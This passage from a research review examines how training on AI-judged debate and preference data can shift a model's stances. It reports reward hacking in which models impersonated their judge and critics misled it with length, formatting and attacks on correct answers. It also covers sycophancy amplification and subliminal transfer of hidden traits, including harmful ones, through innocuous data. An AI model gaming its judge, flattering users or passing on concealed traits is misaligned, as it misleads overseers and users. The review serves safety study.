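The answers discussed so far did not change, but a model in training can learn to write whatever its judge scores highly. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward instead of getting better at the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debate opponent could prevent it. They used competition-style mathematics problems because the answer key showed when the judge was wrong.

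The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

1. In the single-player baseline, a player called Alice solves a problem, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of eight verdicts in favour.
2. In the debate variant, a second player called Bob reads Alice's solution and criticises it before the judge decides. If Alice's reward is $r$, Bob's is $1-r$. The same model plays both roles and learns from both.
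3. In the third, the answer key replaces the judge. This marks the level that a perfect judge might allow.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

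With debate, the judge's verdicts matched the answer key for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The gain of about two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. The evidence comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one with the answer key. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions, so slower learning may account for some of the delay in hacking.

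In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post on the same work, add that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters to emphasize its claims that a solution was wrong. One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but Bob learned to attack them anyway because attacks earned the reward.

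Two side experiments are relevant to preference data. In a preliminary test, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline when the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one. Developers usually build preference pairs by choosing between two answers in this way. The other experiment used only a fifth of the training problems. Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve them did, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes on every problem while each problem needs its own mathematics. Errors from an exploit that works on every problem would add up over a whole dataset.

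Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. In that work, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of these easier problems, which Kenton and colleagues suspect is why Wells and colleagues had to limit how much it could reason before answering. The comparison suggests that a critic alone doesn't protect a judge, and that the result depends on the rules of the debate and the difficulty of the task.

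The judge's ability also matters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, a single critique protected it less, but letting Alice reply made up for much of the loss. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debates without training and found that debate worked better than hearing a single side, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

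### When no answer is correct

Kenton and colleagues knew that the judge was getting worse on mathematics because they could check its decisions against an answer key. If answers supporting immigration earned higher and higher rewards, a developer would have no answer key to show whether the model was arguing better or had learned what the judge rewards.

Models will probably exploit the judge in the same way on subjective questions. Long critiques, bold type and false claims to speak for the judge don't depend on the question being mathematical, and a judge without a calculation to check has less to base its verdict on. Kenton and colleagues likewise expect that on subjective questions judges will find it harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible arguments.

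It is much less clear that debate would still protect the judge. Some of Bob's critiques worked because Alice really had skipped a step. A critic of an answer about immigration can always find a real omission, since any answer gives some considerations more weight than others. Whether leaving out rents is worse than leaving out refugees depends on the judge's values, so even after an honest and skilful debate, the judge could still choose the side it already favoured.

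Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that, on tasks without an answer key, a more powerful judge kept out of training could serve as the ground truth. That seems reasonable for a task such as writing maintainable code, but on immigration the comparison would measure how closely the model agrees with the stronger judge. If both judges had the same bias, drift in that direction would count as progress.

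## How training enlarges or ignores a tilt in the data

Suppose an AI judge picks the answer that supports immigration in 55% of pairs, and the two answers are otherwise equally good. In theory, the usual training objective can push the trained model to support immigration in close to 100% of its answers, rather than 55%. Yet when researchers tracked models' stances through ordinary preference training, the stances moved fairly little. Both findings concern the training step alone, and nearly all of the experiments used chat data or multiple-choice questions. They matter for deliberation data because debates on contested questions can produce pairs of answers with opposing stances, which ordinary preference data lack.

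### From 55% to near-unanimity

The reward-model formula from the start of the report, known as the Bradley–Terry model, converts a preference rate into a gap between scores. If supportive answers ($S$) beat opposing ones ($O$) 55% of the time, the scores that best fit the labels differ by

$$r_S - r_O = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

Preference optimization then looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a single prompt, the standard objective is

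$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The weighted sum of the logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That requires the bracket to have the same value for every answer, and solving for $\pi$ gives

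$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing the supportive probability by the opposing one leaves

$$\frac{\pi(S)}{\pi(O)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(O)} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As in the earlier calculation for majority labels, training multiplies the starting odds by the label odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. The table shows the resulting share of supportive answers for three starting points.

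| Starting share | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 74% | 95% | 99% |

Only a model that starts evenly split and trains with $\beta = 1$ matches the split in the labels. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves a version of this result for both reinforcement learning and DPO, and puts the usual values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, even a 55:45 preference would produce odds of about 500 million to one.

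Some of this sharpening is useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of the disagreement is probably random error. Exaggerating the majority's choice removes such errors, as a majority vote would. But on a topic like immigration, a minority label may reflect a different view rather than a mistake, and exaggerating the majority's choice removes that view as well.

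The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the reward model has learned the 55:45 preference exactly, and that the model can adjust its answers to each prompt freely. It also assumes that answers differ only in stance, so every supportive answer earns the same reward. Real training violates all of these assumptions to some degree. The percentages therefore describe the optimum of the training objective, and a given run may stop well short of them.

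The starting model's lean also matters. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case they call preference collapse. If the starting model almost never gives an answer, the trained model almost never will either, even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. They drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Stopping training early reduces the distortion, but they argue that it can't remove it because the training objective is itself biased.

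Their measurements probably overstate the problem for stances. A long answer is less probable than a short one because it contains more words, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains many of the lopsided pairs. A stance distribution adds up the probabilities of all the answers on each side, so the low probability of one supportive answer is weak evidence of how often the model supports immigration.

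### What moved stances in practice

Bhatia and colleagues measured models' stances at checkpoints throughout training. They first applied SFT to four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion), using one of two public datasets. WildChat contains people's real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote.

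Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers by 0.38, and the share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised the same model's support by 0.15 and left its neutral share almost unchanged. These changes resembled the data, as 72.3% of the WildChat conversations related to the tested topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The people who built these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to promote particular opinions. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals, so much of the model's apparent neutrality may be a habit of declining to answer.

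Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found something similar in four older models of up to 7 billion parameters. Over all of training, agreement with stereotypes about demographic groups rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, and accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by a quarter on average. SFT caused most of both changes.

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using 60,908 pairs from each. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO, the classic reinforcement-learning method, uses a reward model and a KL penalty. SimPO leaves the starting model out of the loss and only trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin. They conclude that preference training caused minimal drift or none.

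"Minimal" slightly understates some of their figures. With UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, though by only 0.01 under DPO. Across the three algorithms and the three topics tabulated (abortion, immigration and climate change), support rose and neutrality fell in all nine cases. One would expect this consistency from directional drift, although the nine results are far from independent because they come from the same pairs. One possible cause is that people who rate answers for helpfulness dislike refusals. Training would then discourage a model from refusing and leave it to answer with whatever lean it already had. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

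They think the changes were small because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they built a dataset with a wide value gap between the two answers. They took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the two standard datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B write one answer in favour of a position and one against it. One version of the dataset always marked the supportive answer as chosen, and the other always marked the opposing answer as chosen. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the 3-billion-parameter Llama that had first been trained on WildChat.

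| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Under DPO, one mostly neutral model came to overwhelmingly support or overwhelmingly oppose abortion, depending only on which answers were labeled "chosen". This is strong evidence that a wide value gap can move stances. It fits less well with the researchers' claim that DPO moves a model only partway when the labels go against its existing lean. Qwen did show that pattern on immigration, where support rose by 0.56 under one set of labels and opposition rose by only 0.16 under the other.

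The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty and SimPO's limited effect to its margin, since the training signal fades once the chosen answer is far enough ahead of the rejected one. But they took each algorithm's settings from earlier recommendations, and DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two. Some of DPO's larger effect may come from larger training updates.

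PPO sometimes shifts a model's stances too. When the starting model had trained on Alpaca and the labels favoured opposition, opposition rose by 0.37 on immigration and by 0.54 on progressive economic policy. The paper prints identical drift figures for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca training, and at least one set is presumably a mistake, so it is unclear which model these results describe.

SimPO training shifted the model much more readily when the labels favoured support than when they favoured opposition, which hints at another route to drift. If training on an equal mix of the two kinds of label had the average effect of the two separate runs, balanced labels would still make the model more supportive. Nobody seems to have tried the mix, and the two kinds of label might interact in ways that separate runs can't show.

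### Why the formula and the experiments can both be right

Only mixed pairs, in which the two answers take different stances, can teach a reward model to prefer a stance. The formula doesn't depend on how many mixed pairs there are. If 5% of pairs are mixed and supportive answers win 55% of those, the score gap is still 0.20 and the optimum is still 88% at $\beta = 0.1$. But having fewer mixed pairs makes the gap harder to learn in a limited number of steps, because weak evidence about stance from a few thousand pairs has to compete with clear evidence about style from many more. Ordinary preference data may therefore cause little drift because training ends before the evidence about stance adds up. A longer run or a weaker penalty could change that.

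PPO can stop far from the optimum, as it did on the synthetic data. The labels were unanimous, and with $\beta$ at 0.05, if the reward model had learned even a 55:45 preference from them, the optimum for an evenly split model would have been 98% support for immigration. Support didn't change at all. The low learning rate is one likely reason. PPO also learns only from answers the model writes itself, so a model that almost never opposes immigration is almost never rewarded for opposing it.

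Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, removed that second obstacle. They used everyday questions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question belonged to one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and they trained separate models toward each end of each dimension. In their reinforcement-learning runs, they calculated the reward and the KL penalty exactly for both answers, so the model didn't have to come across the favoured one by chance.

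Under these conditions, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 trained with SFT chose the favoured side on nearly all held-out questions within a small part of the first pass through the data. Stances also shifted under DPO and reinforcement learning, and more so with a weaker penalty. The shift extended to questions about work and family, which the training had left out, and to free-form answers, although training had used only multiple choice. Some of the reward models were trained on labels split 75/25 or 55/45, and Dierking and colleagues report a growing shift toward the trained side across their set-ups. Each configuration was run only once, but the shifts appeared in both directions on all six dimensions, which random variation is unlikely to produce.

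Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values of $\beta$ reduced drift in DPO. This contradicts Dierking and colleagues' results and the DPO formula, under which smaller values should allow more drift. For PPO, Bhatia and colleagues found that smaller values did allow more drift.

Dierking and colleagues also found that as training went on, the models became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. This loss would not show up in a distribution of the models' stances. Usually the models could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested view. In the final Llama models, both abilities were close to zero on multiple-choice questions. A short round of training on identifying viewpoints brought both back above 90% and left the models' new default opinions largely in place. Default opinions and the ability to represent other views can therefore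 change separately, so a developer who needs models to play opposing sides in a debate has reason to check both.

### Which deliberation data should cause the most drift

Together, these results suggest that drift depends on how often the data contrast one stance with another, how consistently one side wins, and how far training goes. SFT can cause drift without this contrast because it copies whatever mix of stances the texts contain. The expectations below are inferences from experiments on other kinds of data.

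| Deliberation data | Contrast between stances | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a debate's majority answers | Not needed | A quick move toward the majority's stance |
| DPO on majority answers paired with minority ones | Wide, and the same side usually wins | The largest drift, possibly to near-unanimity |
| Debates with assigned sides and a judge | Wide, but the winner varies | Depends on the judge's lean and the length of training |
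| Drafts paired with their revisions | Usually narrow | More change in tone than in stance, unless revisions delete a position |
| Successful negotiations rewarded over failed ones | Between settling and holding out | Fewer firm answers on either side |

Pairing majority and minority answers is the most worrying case because the two answers in every pair reach different conclusions, much like the pairs in the synthetic data that moved Llama so far under DPO.

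SFT and preference optimization can pull a model in opposite directions on the same data. Li and colleagues saw a mild version of this with toxic language. In their data, average toxicity was 0.13 for chosen answers and 0.18 for rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers raised the models' toxicity slightly, and preference optimization then lowered it, though the changes were small enough to be noise. If 70% of chosen answers and 80% of rejected answers supported immigration, SFT would pull an evenly split model toward support. Preference optimization would push it toward opposition, because in most pairs where the two answers disagreed, the chosen one would oppose immigration. A developer who looked only at the chosen answers would predict the wrong direction for preference optimization.

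### When the better answer also takes a side

Suppose that in every pair, the answer that supports immigration is also the better-written one, and the judge picks it 80% of the time. The labels would look the same whether the judge chose based on writing quality alone, support for immigration alone, or both.

A small model of the reward makes the problem exact. Let an answer's score be $r = a\,s + b\,q$, where $s$ is 1 if the answer supports immigration and 0 if it opposes it, and $q$ is 1 for the better-written answer in the pair and 0 for the other. The labels then determine only the sum:

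$$a + b = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

Attributing the judge's preferences entirely to the writing ($a = 0$, $b = 1.39$) fits the data perfectly, and so does attributing them partly to the stance ($a = 0.20$, $b = 1.19$). The labels therefore can't be used to tell whether the judge cared about immigration at all. In the second fit, $a = 0.20$ is the score gap from a 55:45 preference, but with $\beta = 0.1$ and an even start, the optimal model would choose support 88% of the time between two equally well-written answers.

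Exceptions to the pattern can, in principle, separate the two explanations. In pairs where the opposing answer is better written, the supportive answer's lead is $a - b$. If the supportive answer wins 20% of those pairs, then $a - b = -1.39$ and $a$ must be zero. If it wins 27%, $a$ is about 0.20. Even a modest number of such pairs can be enough, provided someone can measure writing quality independently of stance. That is difficult with an AI judge that rates arguments for its own opinion as more fluent.

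This can get worse when models write their own candidate answers, because rewarding the better answers also rewards any opinion that tends to appear in them.

SFT has no comparisons between answers that could separate writing quality from stance. If a developer keeps only the best-written answers and most of them happen to support immigration, the model learns to support immigration as well as to write well.

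### What the case of sycophancy adds

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, allow answers on the same side to earn different rewards. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait an answer either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers with the trait. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among those answers and $m_0$ the average among the rest. At the optimum, the share changes by

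$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model nearly always or nearly never shows the trait, so a model that shows it about half the time can generally shift the most. The direction of the shift depends on the sign of $m_1 - m_0$. When training is gentle, the model shifts toward the group of answers with the higher average reward. When training is strong, the exponential gives the few best answers in each group far more weight than the rest, which can reverse the direction.

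Suppose opposing answers about immigration all score 0.2. Of the supportive answers, 90% score 0 and 10% score 1, so their average is 0.1. If the model starts with equal shares of each, training with $\beta = 1$ lowers the supportive share slightly, to 49%. Stronger optimization, with $\beta = 0.1$, raises it to 99.7%, because the few excellent supportive answers dominate. A developer who compared average scores would have expected the supportive share to fall. In debate data, a side might have a few brilliant arguments and many poor ones, and strong optimization would favour that side.

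Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher average reward either. If supportive answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall. Yet the average log-odds are

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

The reward model would therefore score opposing answers slightly higher on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average over mixed pairs determines the direction of drift under weak optimization if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences. Counting which side won more pairs can give the wrong direction.

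To see how often reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correcting replies scored higher on the majority.

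They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, even though the researchers had measured those tilts on replies from a different model. This is good evidence that measuring a reward model can predict the direction of a change, but picking the best of several replies doesn't alter a model's weights. There is less evidence from training, where a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the same model after SFT alone.

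Rewarding agreement shifts a model's stance only when most users in the training data lean the same way, as in the earlier example of flattery. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for using feedback from written rules or models, which might avoid human raters' biases. But the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers more often than people did, so replacing human raters could instead enlarge the tilt.

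### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

A full test would have models deliberate on contested questions, let a judge or a vote label the results, train a model on them, and compare its stance distribution before and after. No published experiment seems to do all of this, though several cover most of it. Methods that train on debates, such as MACA, were tested for accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used SFT on debate transcripts by people and GPT-4, then DPO on the model's own debates to make it more likely to win under a judge model. It tested whether such debates help the judge answer correctly. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured opinions, but they trained models on one party's interview answers first and then had them debate.

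The negotiation training by Anantaprayoon and colleagues comes closest, since the model deliberated, an AI judge scored the results, and the researchers tested the model's values after training. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the dilemmas, and Qwen3-14B, the model being trained, negotiated each one eight times with a frozen copy of itself. Training made the model more likely to produce the turns from negotiations that scored higher on "Collective Agency". The score was based on a final summary, but the updates applied only to the negotiation turns, so the model was learning how to negotiate.

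During training, the worst score among the eight negotiations rose from about 1.6 to 3.9 out of 5, while the best soon approached the maximum. The share of negotiations ending in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

For the final tests, a different judge, GPT-5.2, compared each pair of answers in both orders, and only verdicts that agreed counted. The tests also included a model trained toward the same objective without negotiation. The figures below are for answers generated with some randomness, as in normal use.

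| Comparison | Win rate on Collective Agency, conflict questions | Win rate on resolving conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained vs. original | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Trained without negotiation vs. original | 58.0% | 41.8% |
| Negotiation-trained vs. trained without negotiation | 51.4% | 72.8% |

The middle row shows that training toward Collective Agency without negotiation unintentionally made the model worse at resolving conflicts than it was before training, often because it proposed high-minded but impractical solutions. Training with negotiation avoided this, though the researchers can't tell whether the bargaining itself or just practice on dilemmas with opposed personas was responsible. On open-ended questions, the negotiation-trained model beat the other trained model on Collective Agency in only 40.4% of comparisons. Scores on instruction-following, science and mathematics tests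 stayed close to the original model's.

None of these tests shows whether the model moved toward one side of the dilemmas, and one published example suggests that it could have. In it, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The original model recommended an anonymous process run through a legal intermediary, while the negotiation-trained model recommended encouraging the client to tell the authorities voluntarily. GPT-5.2 preferred the second answer as more realistic. It may be, but it also puts less weight on protecting the client's identity. The same shift across many dilemmas would be a change in values that neither the win rates nor the agreement rates would reveal.

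For self-critique, the comparison between the public's constitution and Anthropic's did measure political answers after training. But it compared two trained models with each other, so any drift that both constitutions caused would not have shown up.

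## Traits passed on by data that never mention them

A student model's views on immigration might drift even if the developer deletes every debate that touches on politics and trains it only on the rest, such as debates about mathematics. The student would see no pairs of answers that contrast stances on immigration, but in some experiments, models have picked up another model's preferences from text with no visible connection to them, an effect called subliminal learning. Nearly all the evidence concerns the training step and simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and none of it comes from deliberation data.

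### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Their basic experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated with open models, has five steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. It states that the model loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
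2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences.
3. A program discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. SFT trains a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student is a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that learned from an unprompted teacher's numbers.

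*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teachers that gave broadly harmful answers also passed on that tendency through numbers.

Van der Weijden and colleagues ran the closest test to a political value, using politicians as well as animals. The control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. That student's data would have been very hard to filter, judging by a similar check in which a classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers.

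The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and some Qwen students named the teacher's animal less often than the control did.

A student can also name a politician more often without agreeing with that politician. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used only teachers that liked their subject, so the student might have acquired the concept without the preference. Students that favour cats never name the cat as their least favourite, which is a little evidence against this for animals. The trait can also change when it is passed on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour could become a preference for a similar colour in the student. A lean on immigration might likewise become a lean on a related topic, but nobody seems to have tested this.

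### Why a shared base model matters

Traits transfer through numbers most strongly when the teacher and student start from the same base model. The theoretical reason, according to *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), is that imitating a teacher moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

A simplified calculation shows why the subject of the text needn't matter. Let the student start with parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher have parameters $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On a prompt $x$, their outputs then differ by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how each output responds to each parameter. One small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

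$$\delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. A student built on another base model starts from different weights and has a different $J_x$, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

The calculation covers the teacher's change as a whole. It doesn't guarantee that the part responsible for the owl preference will transfer, so it is compatible with the uneven results. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, but most of the experiments instill the trait with a system prompt, which leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged.

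In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a student picks up a trait that its teacher was given by a prompt. A model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. They found that a prompt about loving cats shifts these activations in roughly the same direction whatever the model is doing, a shift researchers call a steering vector. Training the student on numbers the teacher wrote installs a similar shift, and the student then behaves as if it had received the prompt.

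Two interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. When they undid the learned shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. The account also helps explain which traits transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the vector to an untrained model never made it express the preference, and none of those four preferences transferred. Vectors from one model also predicted another model's numbers poorly, which fits the importance of a shared base.

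Other explanations hold that the signal is in the text. According to the token-entanglement account, raising the probability of the word "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, which then appear more often in the teacher's sequences. But Blank and colleagues note that traits still transferred when researchers excluded those numbers. A later account attributes transfer to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested this with teachers that favoured one letter in multiple-choice questions. Leaving the divergence tokens out of training reduced the student's shift to about a quarter of its original size.

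These accounts may describe the same process. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a single internal shift explained 99.5% of the variation in how much training raised each token's score. That shift could be the steering vector, with entanglement describing its effect on the vocabulary.

### Weak correlations that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general explanation that doesn't require a teacher to write the data. Lecture notes with the same title by Syla and Li (2026) derive it step by step. The starting assumption is that the log-probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a system prompt $s$ is approximately a product of two vectors:

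$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \phi(s),\, \psi(p,r)\rangle$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ represents the system prompt $s$, and $\psi(p,r)$ represents the training example $(p,r)$. The effect of an owl-loving prompt is the direction $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no system prompt. An example pushes the student toward owls if $\langle v, \psi(p,r)\rangle$ is positive, and most examples correlate slightly with $v$, whatever their topic.

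Small correlations matter because their effects add up over many examples. Suppose each example pushes the model toward owls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 independent examples, the pushes total about 5, which is smaller than the typical random variation of 10. Over 10,000 examples, they total about 500, against random variation of 100. A person reading individual examples would be unlikely to notice the trend, because each push is mostly noise.

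To test the idea, Aden-Ali and colleagues searched ordinary preference data for pairs that happened to point in a chosen direction. They scored each pair of chosen and rejected answers, $r^+$ and $r^-$, by how much a system prompt increased a model's preference for the chosen one:

$$w = \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p,s)}{P(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}$$

If the chosen answer is normally 3 times as probable as the rejected one, and 3.3 times as probable with the prompt, the score is $\ln 1.1 \approx 0.10$. The researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained a student on them. When the scoring prompt was to answer in Spanish, the student learned to do so even though the original dataset contained no Spanish. The method also transferred animal preferences and the persona of an evil ruler, and it worked across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using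 Text Optimization* (2026) used the same selection method to pass on sycophancy to several student models.

These experiments show that ordinary preference pairs can pass on a hidden trait, but the researchers selected the pairs for that purpose. An unselected dataset would contain some pairs that strengthen the trait and others that weaken it.

### Is it an artefact of cheap training?

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of a model, which is expensive. Many developers and researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a restricted update:

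$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $\alpha$ scales the update, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update can use. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 update has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on this restriction. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences at a range of ranks. Qwen's preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and its preference for eagles at rank 64. Both transferred less well at lower and higher ranks. Full fine-tuning transferred nothing, as Blank and colleagues also found.

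The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the default prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed that prompt. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on behaviour.

However, a model may retain a trait that it stops expressing when the prompt is removed. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that without the default prompt, students trained on numbers never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl-loving direction. A developer who tested a model under only one prompt could therefore miss the trait.

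In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues disputed the link to LoRA in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Lower ranks need higher learning rates, so they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer fell as rank rose. Trained on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

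Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2, and repeating a small dataset did not make up for a lack of new sequences. At high LoRA ranks, where the preference had barely transferred, penalising large updates made it transfer about as strongly as at rank 8. Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favour simple solutions. A single shift toward loving cats may be a simpler way to imitate the teacher than memorising thousands of number patterns.

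For each set-up, they reported results from the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, excluding students whose writing had become incoherent. Their figures therefore show how strong the effect can get, and an ordinary training run may produce a much weaker one. But the results are evidence against the effect being an artefact of LoRA, and a developer with a large dataset can't rule it out by choosing full fine-tuning.

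Using a larger $\beta$ is a common precaution against drift because, according to the formula in the previous section, it keeps a model closer to its starting point. But when Feng and colleagues used DPO to train students on pairs selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, a larger $\beta$ strengthened the transfer of the hidden preference, and a small one prevented it. A setting that limits visible drift might therefore encourage hidden drift.

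### Can the labels alone carry a trait?

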